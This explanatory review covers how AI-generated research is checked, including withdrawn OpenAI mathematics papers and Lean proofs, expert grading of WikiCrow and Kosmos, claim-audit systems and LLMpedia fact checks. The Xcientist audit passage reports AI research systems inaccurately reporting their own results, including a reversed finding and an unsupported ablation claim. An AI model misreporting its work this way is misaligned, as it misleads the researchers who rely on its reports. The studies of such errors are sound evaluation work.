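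One of the withdrawn papers is titled *Algebraicity of Weil classes on split abelian eightfolds*. Abelian varieties are higher-dimensional relatives of the surface of a doughnut, and an eightfold has eight complex dimensions. According to Cao's *André Weil and the Hodge Conjecture*, the mathematician André Weil learned in 1965 of a Hodge class on a four-dimensional abelian variety that nobody could build from the simplest smaller shapes. He realised that it belonged to a whole family of classes, which are now named after him. Weil classes are a natural place to look for a counterexample to the Hodge conjecture. "Algebraicity" means that they come from smaller shapes, as the conjecture predicts.

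A much simpler invented example shows how one wrong sign can invalidate a proof. By a basic theorem, a function with no breaks between 0 and 2, endpoints included, has a largest value there. The function 1/(x² + 1) has no breaks, so the theorem applies. If the formula should have been 1/(x² − 1), it involves division by zero at x = 1 and the theorem doesn't apply. The proof then fails, even if every later step follows correctly from the existence of a largest value.

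To use this theorem in Lean, an author has to supply a proof that the function has no breaks. No such proof exists for the correct formula, so the kernel would reject the argument. None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code. An attempt at a complete formal proof of the first paper's main theorem would have exposed the failed condition, and the model would have had to repair the argument or abandon it.

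A theorem may still be true after its proof is withdrawn. A function with a break can still have a largest value, and somebody may still prove the withdrawn theorems another way. Refuting one would require a counterexample. A knowledge base that had already copied these theorems should therefore mark them as unproved rather than false.

OpenAI revised 14 other manuscripts at the same time. According to an article on the Chinese finance site 金融界, *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), OpenAI repaired proofs, corrected statements and made assumptions and dependencies clearer. One change only updated an outdated citation and affected no proof. A corrected statement can matter much more, because another paper may rely on the old version. OpenAI keeps every earlier version public, so readers can compare versions, but they can also keep citing an old one without noticing that it was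 revised.

The two dependent papers failed even though neither contained a mistake of its own. Other results in the release also depend on each other. One concerns Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, the question of whether an algorithm can always tell if a polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues note that its 62-page proof relies on two other papers from the release, neither of which had been confirmed at the time of their writing. If each of the three papers had a 97% chance of being right, and their errors were independent, the chance that all three were right would be 91%. It could therefore be sensible to formalize the papers that many others use first.

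### How much has a formal proof?

Leech and colleagues count complete Lean proofs for 42% of the 372 problems, or about 156. Buzzard writes in his Xena Project post that around 45% of the 722 papers, or about 325, have some Lean code. These percentages measure different things, because a problem may have several papers and a paper's code may cover only an intermediate result. Neither measures how many formal statements a person has compared with the manuscripts.

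In October, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, Buzzard wrote that nobody had yet applied his tests systematically to the release. He had no reason to expect failures, and pointed out that nothing was stopping people from running the tests.

The corrections so far don't give a reliable error rate. OpenAI withdrew or revised 17 manuscripts on the first day, 2.4% of the release, but an outdated citation is not a mathematical error, and a day is far too short to read 722 research papers. Leech and colleagues regard repairs of this kind as normal in research mathematics. A random sample would give a better estimate. If experts read a random 60 of the roughly 400 papers without Lean code and found no false theorem, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the 400 contained one. At an assumed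 week per paper, this would take one expert more than a year.

Some papers should be easier to check than others. Leech and colleagues count 78 problems, or 21%, on which the result is a counterexample. Readers can sometimes confirm a counterexample with a short calculation, although proving that it has the required properties can also take many pages. The rest are mostly general proofs, for which a reader has to follow the whole argument.

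### Who pays for the checking

Generating the papers took people little effort. Nearly all of them needed only one prompt, and the average result used about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing. Avigad and colleagues write that the release contains "astonishing and important mathematics" but shows disregard for readers. They found most of the written proofs impenetrable and report that many differ from the Lean versions in subtle or significant ways.

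Avigad and colleagues also doubt that formal proofs are worth much if nobody can reuse them. In February 2026, the company Math, Inc. used AI to formalize a result on how densely spheres can fill higher-dimensional space. Another team was already formalizing the same result and tried to clean up the company's code, but found it easier to start over, with plenty of help from AI. Nobody seriously doubted the theorem, so an unreadable proof of it added almost nothing. This objection is weaker for new results like those of October, because knowing that a new theorem is true is already valuable.

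The most hostile response came from the Association for Human Mathematics, a group of professional mathematicians. Its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026), which Terence Tao reposted on his blog, complains that mathematicians had not asked for the work. It accuses OpenAI of ignoring the advisory group it had consulted, which had asked AI companies not to test advanced problems on private models. According to Constantin, the advisory group had also asked companies to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result. OpenAI published the average computing cost and the number of problems tried, but it released prompts and summaries of the reasoning for only ten results.

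More prompts would help people judge how much of a result was the model's own work, but would do little to help them find errors such as a wrong sign. For that, readers need clearer proofs or more Lean code.

There is also a good case for publishing early. If OpenAI had kept the results private until specialists had checked all of them, mathematicians might have spent years on problems that a model had already solved. OpenAI says it wants to enable further progress, and other researchers can build on a theorem only once they know about it. Leech and colleagues report that researchers have already built on the zeta function result. Publishing also lets far more people look for mistakes. An OpenAI spokesperson described correction and withdrawal as part of an iterative process, as with other research manuscripts, according to 金融界.

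This argument is strongest for the results with complete formal proofs, because outsiders mostly need to check the statements. For the rest, OpenAI is asking other people to do work it hasn't done, and a specialist who spends a month finding a fatal error gets very little for it. The company could have released the formalized results first and the others in smaller batches, or listed those without complete formal proofs as solved by its model without asking anyone to rely on the papers. It has promised to fund workshops and conferences on major AI results and to release more Lean code as it gets it, which should shift some of the work back to OpenAI.

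Formalizing is also getting easier. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026), a guest post on Buzzard's blog, describes how the mathematician Mitchell Taylor used AI to verify his own papers in Lean, and it includes instructions for anyone who subscribes to a leading model. Authors are well placed to do this because they know what they meant to prove. A company with hundreds of papers written by a model has no such author to ask, so somebody else has to learn each subject well enough to read the theorem statements.

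### Why this reaches little of biology or chemistry

A formal proof shows that a conclusion follows from definitions and assumptions, which is usually all a mathematician needs to establish. Most claims in biology and chemistry are about what happens in a cell or a flask, so checking them requires experiments or observations.

Suppose an encyclopedia says that a drug leaves the blood at a rate proportional to the amount still there, with a rate constant of 0.1 per hour, so half of the drug is gone after about 7 hours. Lean can check the half-life calculation, which is ln 2 divided by 0.1, or 6.9 hours. It can't check that the drug behaves this way in patients or that anyone measured 0.1. If the true constant is 0.2, the half-life is 3.5 hours, and a doctor who trusts the proof will get the dosing wrong.

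Formal methods can still help with the mathematical parts of these sciences, such as a derivation in chemical kinetics or the proof behind a statistical test. But they would not catch false background knowledge, the most common kind of error in Sun and colleagues' biology chains, because a formal proof would include it as an assumption. A checker has to compare most statements about genes, proteins or drugs with published papers and experimental data.

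## WikiCrow and Kosmos, research summaries graded by scientists

WikiCrow writes encyclopedia articles about human genes and cites research papers, so an expert can look up the source of almost any statement. FutureHouse, a non-profit research organisation in San Francisco, built it on PaperQA2, a program that answers questions from scientific papers. *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024) describes both systems and reports how scientists graded the articles. The scores are mainly of historical interest because the models, such as GPT-4-Turbo, are long out of date, but the grading method is still useful.

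### From papers to an article

The paper's sample article is about FAM83H, a gene whose mutations can make tooth enamel soft and thin. For each gene, WikiCrow sends PaperQA2 four requests, about its structure, function, interactions and clinical significance. PaperQA2 handles a request in four steps:

1. A model turns the request into a keyword search, and the software collects matching papers and splits them into passages.
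2. The software ranks the passages by similarity to the request. A model then summarises each of the top 25, notes which gene it is about and scores its relevance out of 10.
3. Starting from papers with high-scoring passages, the software looks for more papers that they cite or that cite them.
4. A model writes the section from the best summaries, with citations at the ends of sentences. Its instructions are to reply "I cannot answer" if the summaries don't contain enough information.

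The model in charge can repeat the search with different keywords before the section is written. GPT-4-Turbo then adds an overview, and a script joins the parts. An article took about 8 minutes and cost $4.48 on average.

The model that writes the section is given only summaries of the papers, so a mistake in a summary can end up in the article with a real citation attached. During development, the team most often saw WikiCrow confuse genes with similar names or misread tables. Noting the gene for each passage seems to have helped, because the graders later found confused genes in only 2 of 171 statements.

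### What the graders checked

Only 3,639 of the 19,255 human protein-coding genes had a Wikipedia article longer than a stub. The team picked 300 of these genes at random and drew 500 statements from their articles. The statements covered 240 genes, and WikiCrow wrote articles on the same ones. The team then paired each Wikipedia statement with a random WikiCrow statement about the same gene. A statement could contain several sentences, and one bad sentence failed the whole statement.

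Four paid experts graded the statements without knowing which encyclopedia they came from. The team had removed the formatting and replaced the references with random numbers, although a grader might still have recognised the writing style. Of the 375 gradings, 340 counted. The experts set aside the rest because the statements weren't about biology or the experts couldn't open their sources.

| | WikiCrow | Wikipedia |
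|---|---|---|
| Cited and supported | 142 (83.0%) | 104 (61.5%) |
| No citation | 6 (3.5%) | 23 (13.6%) |
| Cited but not supported | 23 (13.5%) | 42 (24.9%) |

The share in the last row can include true statements, because the graders judged only whether the cited source supported each statement. Their instructions told them to ignore whether other sources did. For example, an article might correctly say that FAM83H mutations make enamel soft but cite a paper about skin cells. That statement would fail, as would a false statement that the mutations make enamel unusually hard, but only the false one would mislead a reader who never opens the sources.

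The team reviewed the failures to separate problems with content from problems with citation. In 12 of WikiCrow's 23 failures, the statement contradicted its sources, went further than they did or had no support in any of them. In another 10, a different source in the article probably supported the statement, or the citation was too vague. The remaining statement was trivial. Of Wikipedia's 42 failures, 26 were problems with content and 16 with citation. By this count, 7% of WikiCrow's statements and 15% of Wikipedia's had a problem with their content. Some of these statements may still be true, even though nothing in the article supports them.

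These percentages are rough, since experts agreed on only 31 of the 40 statements that more than one of them graded. As with Nature's blind reviews, this disagreement affects the absolute rates more than the comparison.

### Better than which people?

For the articles, "superhuman" in the paper's title means better than Wikipedia. Some of the grading rules favored WikiCrow. For example, a true statement didn't count as supported if it had no citation or cited a database the reader would have to search. But WikiCrow's lead doesn't depend on these rules. Sources supported 86% of WikiCrow's cited statements and 71% of Wikipedia's. WikiCrow also had fewer content problems (12 against Wikipedia's 26), a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. Leaving out stubs made the comparison harder for WikiCrow, since Wikipedia had nothing better than a stub for 81% of the genes.

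In 2024, WikiCrow's articles followed their sources more faithfully than Wikipedia's gene articles did. The test doesn't show that they were better than articles a geneticist would write from the same papers, because no geneticist wrote any for comparison. Like *FActScore*, the test didn't count omissions.

The team did compare PaperQA2 with scientists on a different task, answering multiple-choice questions about details buried in recent papers. Nine people who had a PhD or were working on one got about a week, full use of the internet and a bonus for good results. PaperQA2 was right on 85% of the questions it answered, and the people were right on 74% of theirs. But PaperQA2 left more questions unanswered, so its score over all the questions was 66%, about the same as the people's 68%. Calling PaperQA2 "superhuman" is fair for the accuracy of the answers it gave, but too strong for scientific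 synthesis in general.

### Kosmos and its conclusions

*Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Edison Scientific, a company that shares several researchers with FutureHouse. A scientist gives the system a dataset and a research goal, and it runs its own analyses and searches the literature for up to 12 hours. An average run involves 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers. The system then writes reports in which every statement cites either a paper or a piece of code.

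Outside scientists graded 102 statements from three reports. They had to repeat the analysis with their own code or search the literature themselves, and unlike WikiCrow's graders, they were not supposed to look at the citations. They were therefore testing whether a statement was true, rather than whether its source supported it. For interpretations, which combine several findings into a conclusion, they assumed the findings were correct and judged whether the conclusion was reasonable.

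| Type of statement | What the grader did | Accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | Repeated the analysis | 47 of 55 (85.5%) |
| Literature | Searched for support in papers | 23 of 28 (82.1%) |
| Interpretation | Judged whether the conclusion followed | 11 of 19 (57.9%) |

(The counts come from working backwards from the percentages, which fit no other split of 102 statements.)

With only 19 interpretations, their true accuracy could be from about 36% to 77%. But the gap between interpretations and the other two types is probably real, because a difference this large would occur only about 2% of the time if all three types were equally accurate.

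The overall figure of 79.4% is hard to compare with anything. The company chose the three reports and described them as representative. The experts were told in the grading instructions that an AI system had produced the findings, and they graded no reports by human scientists. WikiCrow's 83% is a different measure because its graders checked citations.

The graders assumed that the underlying findings were right, so errors in those findings can't explain the weak interpretations. In practice, such errors reduce accuracy further. If a conclusion rests on two data findings that are each right 85.5% of the time, and errors are independent, the findings and the conclusion are all right only about 42% of the time.

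One of the rejected interpretations drew a conclusion that didn't follow from the data, even if every number was right. The data came from mice whose brains were protected from injury when their bodies cooled. Kosmos found that polyunsaturated fats made up 31.0% of one class of brain fats in the cold mice and 30.0% in similar mice that were kept warm. It concluded that this was an adaptation to cold that could help preserve the brain's cell membranes. The grader objected that untreated mice were in between, at 30.6%, and that such a small change might not affect the membranes.

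Mitchener and colleagues suspect that Kosmos confuses statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones, and graders noted that it tends to overstate its claims. Conclusions are probably also harder than findings for models in general. A model can take a finding directly from a program's output or a sentence in a paper, but a conclusion also has to rule out other explanations, which may not appear in anything the model has retrieved. Experts may also disagree more about whether a conclusion is reasonable than about a correlation.

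This matters for encyclopedias because much of their value comes from connecting facts. The "narrative bridges" in SciencePedia's articles make such connections, and its builders published no expert grades for them.

### Auditing claims one by one

It would be more informative to record, for each statement, both whether the cited source supports it and whether it is true. *CompareDR* (2026), a test for AI research reports, does this with a model judge, which first checks whether the cited source supports the claim, then whether all the available evidence does. A source that supports only part of a claim counts as partial support, and failing to obtain a source doesn't count as a contradiction.

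Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, propose that research systems should keep such information from the start. For every claim, the system would store:

- the sources, each with the relevant excerpt, a link and the time of retrieval
- the reasoning steps between source and claim, with the type of inference and the model that made it
- labelled links between these, such as "supports" or "contradicts", with a strength from 0 to 1 for support

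They suggest four measures. Coverage is the share of claims that a reader can trace all the way to a source, and soundness is the share of citations whose source supports the claim. Contradiction transparency is the share of conflicts between sources that the report mentions. Audit effort is the average number of minutes an expert needs to check a claim.

The proposal would make a report like Kosmos's easier to check, but it hasn't been shown to catch any errors. The paper illustrates it with a made-up three-claim report, where an ordinary system scores 0.33 for coverage and the proposed one scores 1. A stored reasoning step is also just more text from a model, and the answer may not depend on it, as the earlier example of arithmetic mistakes planted in DeepSeek-R1 models' reasoning showed. The paper's definition of "auditable" is also hard to meet, because checking must take much less effort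 than generating. WikiCrow needed 8 minutes to write an article, and no expert can check 1,200 words on a gene in much less time than that.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*. They built Xcientist, which designs and runs computer-science experiments and records how each claim came about. A model then audited claims from Xcientist and three other systems, checking whether cited papers contained what the system attributed to them, whether the code that ran matched the described method, and whether the results supported the conclusion.

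The first audit confirmed few mismatches, 3 in 362 checks for Xcientist and 14 in 344 for the other systems. The bigger difference was in unverifiable claims, which made up 7% of the checks for Xcientist and 50% for the others. A stronger model with web access then looked for the missing evidence and found support for most of these claims. It also found 1 more mismatch for Xcientist and 34 more for the others, about one in five of their unverifiable claims, which brought the totals to 4 (1%) and 48 (14%).

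Some of the errors would be very hard to notice in a finished report. One system, AI-Scientist-v2, wrote that a training technique helped slightly on one heat-flow problem and hurt on two others. Its own files showed the opposite in all three cases. Another system, Xcientist, wrote that one part of its model was essential because performance collapsed without it. The code had only skipped training that part and still used its output, so the test didn't show how the model would perform without it.

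The team that built Xcientist also ran the audit, and all three research tasks were computational, so the results may not carry over to biology. People reviewed 20 of the model's verdicts and kept 14 (70%). They changed the other six to "supported", mostly because they found records missing from the model's input. The 20 cases weren't a random sample, so the 70% figure isn't an estimate of the audit's accuracy.

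### What expert grading costs

WikiCrow's graders earned $10 per statement, or $20 if they finished more than 50 by a deadline. The whole evaluation therefore cost roughly $4,000 to $7,500 in basic pay and bonuses, which is cheap for a comparison of two encyclopedias. Grading everything is another matter:

| | Statements | Cost at $10 to $20 each |
|---|---|---|
| One WikiCrow article | 25 (assumed) | $250 to $500 |
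| Articles on all 19,255 genes | about 480,000 | $4.8 to $9.6 million |
| An encyclopedia of SciencePedia's starting size | 10 million (assumed earlier) | $100 to $200 million |

Writing the gene articles would have cost about $86,000, so grading them would cost 56 to 112 times as much. The last row may be too high, because WikiCrow's statements were often longer than a single claim. But the one minute per claim assumed at the start of this reference now looks too low. The team paid some question writers $50 an hour, and $10 pays for 12 minutes of work at that rate. Ten million claims at 12 minutes each would take one person 1,000 working years.

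Finding the right experts is also difficult. *DeepFact* (2026), which tests the checking of AI research reports, describes a pilot in which people with PhD-level knowledge of one area of language-model research were slower and made more mistakes when checking reports on another area. Some claims could take hours to check.

Kosmos's reports take even more work to check. A report contains up to about 100 claims, and if the mix is the same as in the graded sample, 54 of those 100 come from data analysis. Mitchener and colleagues assume that a scientist needs two hours for each analysis, so repeating all 54 would take 108 hours, or nearly three working weeks, for a report that Kosmos produces in half a day.

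A publisher with a limited budget could start by grading the interpretations, which made up 19% of the statements in the Kosmos sample but 38% of the errors (8 of 21). Grading them required no new data analysis. The publisher would still need to grade a small random sample of the other statements, and could use automatic claim checking, which costs far less, for the rest.

### When the papers are wrong

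A grader who checks a statement against a paper will miss any error in the paper itself. Skarlinski and colleagues also used PaperQA2 to look for contradictions between papers. Their software extracted an average of 35 claims from each of 93 random biology papers and flagged an average of 2.3 per paper as contradicted elsewhere in the literature. Experts agreed with 70% of a sample of these flags, which works out to 1.6 contradictions per paper.

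The team calls this a lower bound, but the experts had read the software's reasoning before deciding. When experts judged a mixed set of claims without seeing that reasoning, they agreed with the software on 60% of the claims and with each other on 76%.

In one of the flagged cases, a 2010 paper linked high levels of the protein LEF1 in colorectal cancer to longer survival, and a paper published a year later linked them to shorter survival. An encyclopedia article could cite either one and pass WikiCrow's grading. Other contradictions arise because later research updates earlier findings. A 1985 paper reported that a certain protein occurs only in the fluid inside cells, and later studies also found it elsewhere. A grader who opens only the 1985 paper will approve an outdated statement. Published papers can also contain invented citations, so following the references back doesn't always help.

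Kosmos's graders relied less on any single paper, but they repeated Kosmos's analyses on the same data. If a laboratory had mixed up two groups of mice, Kosmos and the grader would reach the same wrong result. New data can expose such a mistake. Mitchener and colleagues had their software repeat its analysis of ageing brain cells in mice on another research group's measurements, and it found the same pattern, though a weaker one.

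## LLMpedia, an encyclopedia written from a model's memory

The articles in LLMpedia come entirely from model memory and cite no sources, whereas WikiCrow and Kosmos look things up before they write. Anyone who wants to check an LLMpedia article therefore has to find the evidence first. For *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had three models write roughly 1.3 million of these articles and then checked a sample of the claims.

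Saeed and Razniewski wanted to find out what models believe about subjects that no tester thought to ask about. Leading models score above 90% on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic and general knowledge, but people chose its questions, and a model could do well on them and still be unreliable about millions of other things. They therefore let each model generate its own subjects and write about them.

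### A hundred million short facts

Razniewski had already tried this with a simpler format. In *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o-mini for facts about the American engineer Vannevar Bush. Each fact had a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Vannevar Bush, affiliation, MIT". The software then asked about MIT and every other name in the answers, and so on. The resulting collection, GPTKB, contained 101 million facts about 2.9 million subjects. Building it took 27 hours and cost $3,500.

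Another model compared 1,000 of these facts with search results and rated 31% true, 61% plausible, 1% implausible and 7% false, so the search results neither confirmed nor refuted most of them. GPTKB also omitted facts that followed from others. Only 8,000 of its 318,000 statements about who is married to whom also appeared with the spouses reversed. Some subjects were made up, such as "Officer K.I.T.T. XVI", one of a series of fictional characters that GPT-4o-mini kept extending.

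A second version used the stronger GPT-4.1. In *GPTKB v1.5*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) report that a model rated 75.5% of a sample true and 19.5% false. People who checked 100 facts found 75% true and 14% false, and couldn't decide about the rest. The newest version, *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026), is smaller, with 38.4 million facts, but does more to separate subjects that share a name.

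### From one article to a million

LLMpedia extends the method from short facts to whole articles:

1. A model receives a subject, beginning with Vannevar Bush again, and writes six or seven section headings to suit it.
2. It writes an article under those headings, with links to other subjects, as in Wikipedia.
3. Software filters the links and adds new subjects to a queue.
4. The model takes the next subject from the queue.

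The filtering is necessary because the same names keep coming up. GPT-5-mini's articles contained 70.2 million links. The software first merged repeated links and spelling variants such as "U.S." and "US". The model then rejected generic terms such as "engineer". When two remaining names seemed to mean the same thing, the model compared the openings of their articles and merged duplicates such as "Deutschland" and "Germany". This left about 1.06 million subjects, 1.5% of the original number of links.

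This works well for subjects with many names. The software merged 1,814 variants of the University of Oxford's name, each of which might otherwise have had its own article. But it can also wrongly merge different subjects that share a name. If one article mentions Dresden in Germany and another mentions an American town called Dresden, and both are written as just "Dresden", the software treats them as one place.

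GPT-5-mini wrote about a million articles, and two open models, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3, wrote about 120,000 each. The rest came from smaller runs on chosen topics. All three models started from Bush, but when the researchers compared 120,000 subjects from each, only 7.3% of the combined subjects appeared in all three sets. A model can link to something that doesn't exist and later write a fluent article about it.

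### How the claims are checked

Automatic claim checking splits a text into claims, fetches evidence and has a model compare the two. Each claim is usually labeled "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". According to *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026), a 2018 collection of claims called FEVER introduced these labels for checks against Wikipedia.

*FActScore* checked the claims in model-written biographies and labelled each one supported or not supported. Wikipedia supported 58% of ChatGPT's claims overall, but the share fell from 80% to 16% as the people became more obscure. According to *HalluLens* (2025), a later system called SAFE replaced Wikipedia with a search engine. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) skipped statements that can't be checked, such as opinions and advice. It defined three labels but combined refuted and unverifiable claims when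 scoring, because human labellers found that the evidence contradicted only 9 of 320 claims and was inconclusive for another 135 (42%).

Saeed and Razniewski distinguish between claims that are supported, refuted and unverifiable ("insufficient" in the paper). A small model, GPT-4.1-nano, chooses up to ten claims from an article. The software then fetches the Wikipedia article about the same subject or, in a separate check, up to three web pages, mostly from a list of 133 approved sites. GPT-4.1-nano also labels each claim.

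The search uses only the subject's name, so an invented claim can't steer it towards pages that happen to repeat the claim. However, the evidence may be on a page about something else. One biography in the *FActScore* experiments correctly said that Zamfir Arbore was on the staff of *Românul*. Wikipedia's page about *Românul* confirmed this, but its page about Arbore didn't mention it, and an annotator wrongly marked the claim as unsupported.

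The judge may call a claim refuted only if the evidence explicitly contradicts it. If the evidence doesn't address the claim, the judge marks it unverifiable. *FActScore*'s annotators were sometimes stricter. They rejected a claim that the actress Julia Faye appeared in the 1934 film *Cleopatra* because neither's Wikipedia page mentioned the other. That seems reasonable for an actress with a detailed page, which should list her film roles, but it would be unfair for somebody with a three-sentence page. LLMpedia's rule avoids this, but it also means the judge will rarely catch an invented claim.

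### Two scores from the same counts

The study uses two main scores. Precision is the number of supported claims divided by the number of supported plus refuted claims. The true rate is the number of supported claims divided by the number of all claims, including unverifiable ones.

A companion paper, Saeed and Razniewski's *LLMPEDIA* (2026), gives the example of GPT-5-mini's article about the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a society for research on language technology. Wikipedia supported four of the article's claims, refuted none and left six unverifiable. Precision is therefore 4/4, or 100%, and the true rate is 4/10, or 40%. When the researchers switched to web pages, they found support for five of the six.

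"True rate" is a misleading name because the score measures how many claims the evidence supports, not how many are true. At least nine of these ten claims seem to be true. Precision can make claims look more accurate than they are. If GPT-5-mini had invented all six unverifiable claims, precision would still be 100% as long as Wikipedia didn't contradict them.

### What the audit found

The main results come from 1,000 random articles written by GPT-5-mini. Wikipedia covered the subjects of 567 of them. The researchers searched the web for the other 433 and found usable pages for 311.

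| Articles | Supported | Refuted | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 567 on subjects Wikipedia covers | 68.4% | 1.2% | 30.5% |
| 311 on subjects Wikipedia lacks | 57.6% | 0.6% | 41.8% |

The second row leaves out the 122 articles for which the software found no usable evidence. If their claims count as unverifiable, the share of supported claims falls from 57.6% to 41% for subjects that Wikipedia lacks, and is about 57% for all 1,000 articles.

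The supported share also falls with distance from the first article. An article that Bush's article links to is one step away, an article that one of those links to is two steps away, and so on. This table covers only subjects with a Wikipedia article:

| Steps from Vannevar Bush | Articles checked | Supported | Refuted | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 184 | 84.6% | 1.1% | 14.4% |
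| 4 | 134 | 72.6% | 1.4% | 26.0% |
| 6 | 102 | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |

The 94% figure comes from only ten articles. The lower figures are more typical of the collection, because about 96% of its subjects are at least four steps away.

Ten claims are a small part of a typical LLMpedia article, which has 885 words and would contain about 200 claims at the density of ChatGPT's biographies in the *FActScore* study (about 35 claims in 155 words). The model that picks the ten also doesn't pick them at random. If it mostly picks prominent facts near the beginning, the results will overstate accuracy, because *FActScore* found more errors in the later parts of a text.

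Before the main run, the researchers tested different settings on 500 articles each. Raising GPT-5-mini's reasoning effort from "minimal" to "low" reduced precision in all four comparisons. With the other settings as in the main run, precision fell from 94.7% to 90.7%, and the refuted share rose from 4.5% to 8.2%. The researchers think longer reasoning led the model to add speculative details. This is plausible for a model that can't look anything up, but they compared only two low settings, so the result is weak evidence about models that reason at length.

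Precision rose from 94.7% to 96.2% when the model first wrote a fact sheet containing only facts it was at least 75% confident about. The researchers left this step out of the main run to save about $850 per million articles, though checking the articles afterwards would cost much more.

### The human check of the judge

One person reviewed 129 of the judge's verdicts, including 99 based on evidence from Wikipedia, 33 of each kind. The reviewer agreed with 88% of the "supported" verdicts, 82% of the "refuted" ones and 94% of the "unverifiable" ones. The reviewer saw the same evidence as the judge, so this tests whether the judge's verdicts fit the evidence, not whether the claims were true.

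Saeed and Razniewski argue that the judge's mistakes largely cancel out, because the reviewer counted 37 supported claims where the judge had counted 33. But this depends on the sample having equal numbers of each label. In the actual audit, supported claims outnumber unverifiable ones by more than two to one, so claims wrongly labeled as supported affect the result more. If the judge errs on each label as often as in the sample, the supported share drops from 68.4% to about 62%. This estimate is rough because it is based on 33 verdicts per label.

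The published figures are also inconsistent. Agreement on 82% of 33 refuted claims means the reviewer considered 27 of them refuted, but the paper gives the reviewer's total for that label as 24. For the web evidence, it reports 93.3% agreement on ten cases, which is impossible. Automatic checkers can also differ a lot. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), one checker flagged 28.8% of claims as unsupported, while another flagged 11.0% of the same claims.

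### Missing evidence or false claims?

Saeed and Razniewski say the 68.4% is more than 21 points below GPT-5-mini's score on MMLU, and they attribute the gap to missing evidence rather than false claims. In their view, the model has learned many facts about obscure subjects that Wikipedia doesn't cover, so the check can't confirm them.

The counts alone can't establish this. The share of true claims is 68.4% if all the unverifiable claims are false, about 84% if half are true, and 98.9% if all are true. The last figure would put the model above its MMLU score. All three figures fit a refuted share of 1.2%, because Wikipedia seldom contradicts a detail that a model has made up.

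For example, LLMpedia's *Science*, another article by GPT-5-mini, wrongly gives Bell Labs as an example of "venture-backed innovation". Bell Labs was the research arm of the telephone company AT&T. If the judge checked this claim, it would probably label it unverifiable, because a search for "science" is unlikely to return a page that explains who funded Bell Labs.

The researchers' best argument is that precision hardly changes with distance, falling from 97.9% at one step to 96.5% at six. They reason that if the model were making up more and more, the refuted share should grow too. But precision covers only facts that the Wikipedia article mentions, and GPT-5-mini probably learned many of those from Wikipedia itself, so its accuracy on them is a poor guide to its accuracy on everything else. Precision was also higher at two steps (98.7%), so the share of errors among the decided claims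 rose from 1.3% at two steps to 3.5% at six.

The question is hard to settle with these data because less evidence exists about obscure subjects and models also know less about them. Both would raise the unverifiable share as the articles move away from Bush. Wikipedia supported 86% of LLMpedia's claims about 1,000 heavily edited subjects, a higher share than for Grokipedia, but this doesn't help much because models know those subjects well.

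Comparing models avoids this problem. The researchers checked articles on 1,000 subjects that all three models had written about, using the same Wikipedia pages for each model. Wikipedia supported 88.6% of GPT-5-mini's claims and 79.1% of Llama's. Given their precision, roughly 10% of GPT-5-mini's claims and 17% of Llama's must have been unverifiable. Missing pages can't explain this difference. Llama may have written vaguer claims, but it is unlikely to have produced more obscure truths than GPT-5-mini, which had higher precision. So some of Llama's extra unverifiable claims are probably false, and some of GPT-5-mini's unverifiable claims probably are too.

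GPTKB provides more evidence, because its checkers searched for each fact separately. In version 1.5, 14% to 19.5% of facts were false, far above LLMpedia's 1.2%, although both collections come from models writing from memory. Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, looked at 50 facts that they couldn't confirm. In 32 of them the object was wrong, usually because it belonged to something related. For example, William McKinley, a US president who died in 1901, was listed as the current representative of a district in Ohio. However, GPTKB came from GPT-4.1 and LLMpedia from GPT-5-mini, and some of GPTKB's errors arose when software merged similar relations.

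Ghosh and colleagues also found something that favours Saeed and Razniewski. GPT-4.1's accuracy stayed about the same as the collection moved away from Bush, even though fewer and fewer subjects appeared in Wikidata, Wikipedia's companion database. If the same is true of GPT-5-mini, much of the drop from 94% to 56% does come from thinner evidence. (In the original GPTKB, from the weaker GPT-4o-mini, quality did decline with distance.)

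People who search for evidence on each claim also find more errors. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had three annotators check each of 1,913 claims from 11 models' answers. The annotators found 48.6% supported, 13.1% refuted and 29.2% unverifiable, and the rest weren't claims that can be true or false. About one in five of the claims they could decide was wrong, compared with fewer than one in fifty for LLMpedia. The questions came from misleading posts on Japanese social media, so they were probably harder than average.

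Together, these findings suggest that many of the unverifiable claims are true and a substantial number are false. Saeed and Razniewski have become more cautious. In the September 2026 companion paper, they describe the unverifiable claims as "long-tail knowledge or plausible hallucination, the evidence cannot tell". This is the right conclusion from their data, but elsewhere in the paper they still write that the model's main failure is "silence, not error".

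Checking a random sample of the unverifiable claims would narrow the range. Niwa and colleagues paid about $7.50 per claim, so checking 200 claims would cost $1,500, less than half of what the LLMpedia project spent on commercial models. If checkers again left about 29% undecided, the range for the true share would shrink from 30 points to about 9, plus a few points of sampling error. Until then, readers should treat unverifiable claims as unchecked, and publishers shouldn't count them as errors or successes.

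### What the study shows about science

The study includes articles on quantum physics to test whether political instructions change their framing, not whether they are correct. The researchers told GPT-5-mini and Llama to write neutral, left-leaning and conservative versions, then counted words from fixed lists. Only one difference was statistically significant: GPT-5-mini's left-leaning articles used about four more words per thousand from a list that includes "empirical" and "rational" than its neutral ones did. Articles on three historical topics had 37 significant differences.

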